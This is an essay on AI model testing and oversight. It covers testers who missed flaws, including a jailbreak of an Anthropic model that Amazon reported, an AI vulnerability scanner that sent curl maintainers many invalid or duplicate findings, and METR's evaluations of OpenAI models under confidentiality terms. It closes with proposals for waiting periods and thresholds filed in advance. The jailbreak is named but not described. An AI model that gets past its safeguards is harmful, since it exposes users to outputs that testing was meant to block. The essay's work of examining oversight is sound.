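Testers have sometimes failed to find a flaw in time. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 after the weights were public, and government testers had evaluated Anthropic's model before Amazon reported the jailbreak. More time would help in the first case if the developer gave notice. In the second, different testers may have helped more than extra time for the same ones, since people who use a model for their own work may try things that official testers do not.

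Convincing people of a finding can be difficult when most reports come from machines. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities. In an earlier case it describes, only one of five findings about curl was a real vulnerability. Maintainers who see many false alarms may reasonably give the next report less attention, even if it is correct.

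Anthropic's own figures are more encouraging, with outside reviewers confirming 94.2% of the findings they had examined by November. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how that rate accounts for 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered three totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates. Reviewing a report carefully before sending it makes it more credible but uses up part of the waiting period.

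Independent evaluators have a different credibility problem, because they often need the developer's permission to publish. METR worked on gpt-oss under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI made METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions. METR accepted similar conditions when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it a low-risk improvement over earlier models. Readers cannot check all the evidence for that judgment, though it may well be right.

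When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it could comment publicly on whether the company's redactions were justified. This seems a good compromise because it lets the developer protect secrets and tells readers whether the evaluator thinks something important is missing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed going further by letting a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that a developer would exclude them after an unflattering report.

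Officials can also believe a finding too readily, as they may have done when they took Fable 5 off the market without giving public reasons. Requiring them to give written reasons, even confidentially to a judge, would make mistakes easier to correct.

The most common failure has probably been that people could not act on what they learned. Volunteers received correct reports about their software but had no time to fix it. METR suggested improvements to OpenAI's tests but had no say in the release. It also asked what result would have put gpt-oss in the "High" category. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Without knowing them, METR could not argue that a particular result obliged OpenAI to stop.

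A waiting period could address this if the developer had to file its threshold with the regulator before testing began. The testers would then know what they were looking for, and a developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to keep waiting or persuade a judge that the test was wrong. Volunteers who maintain software would need other help, such as money for programmers or reports that include fixes, because another 30 days would achieve little if they already had a year's worth of work.
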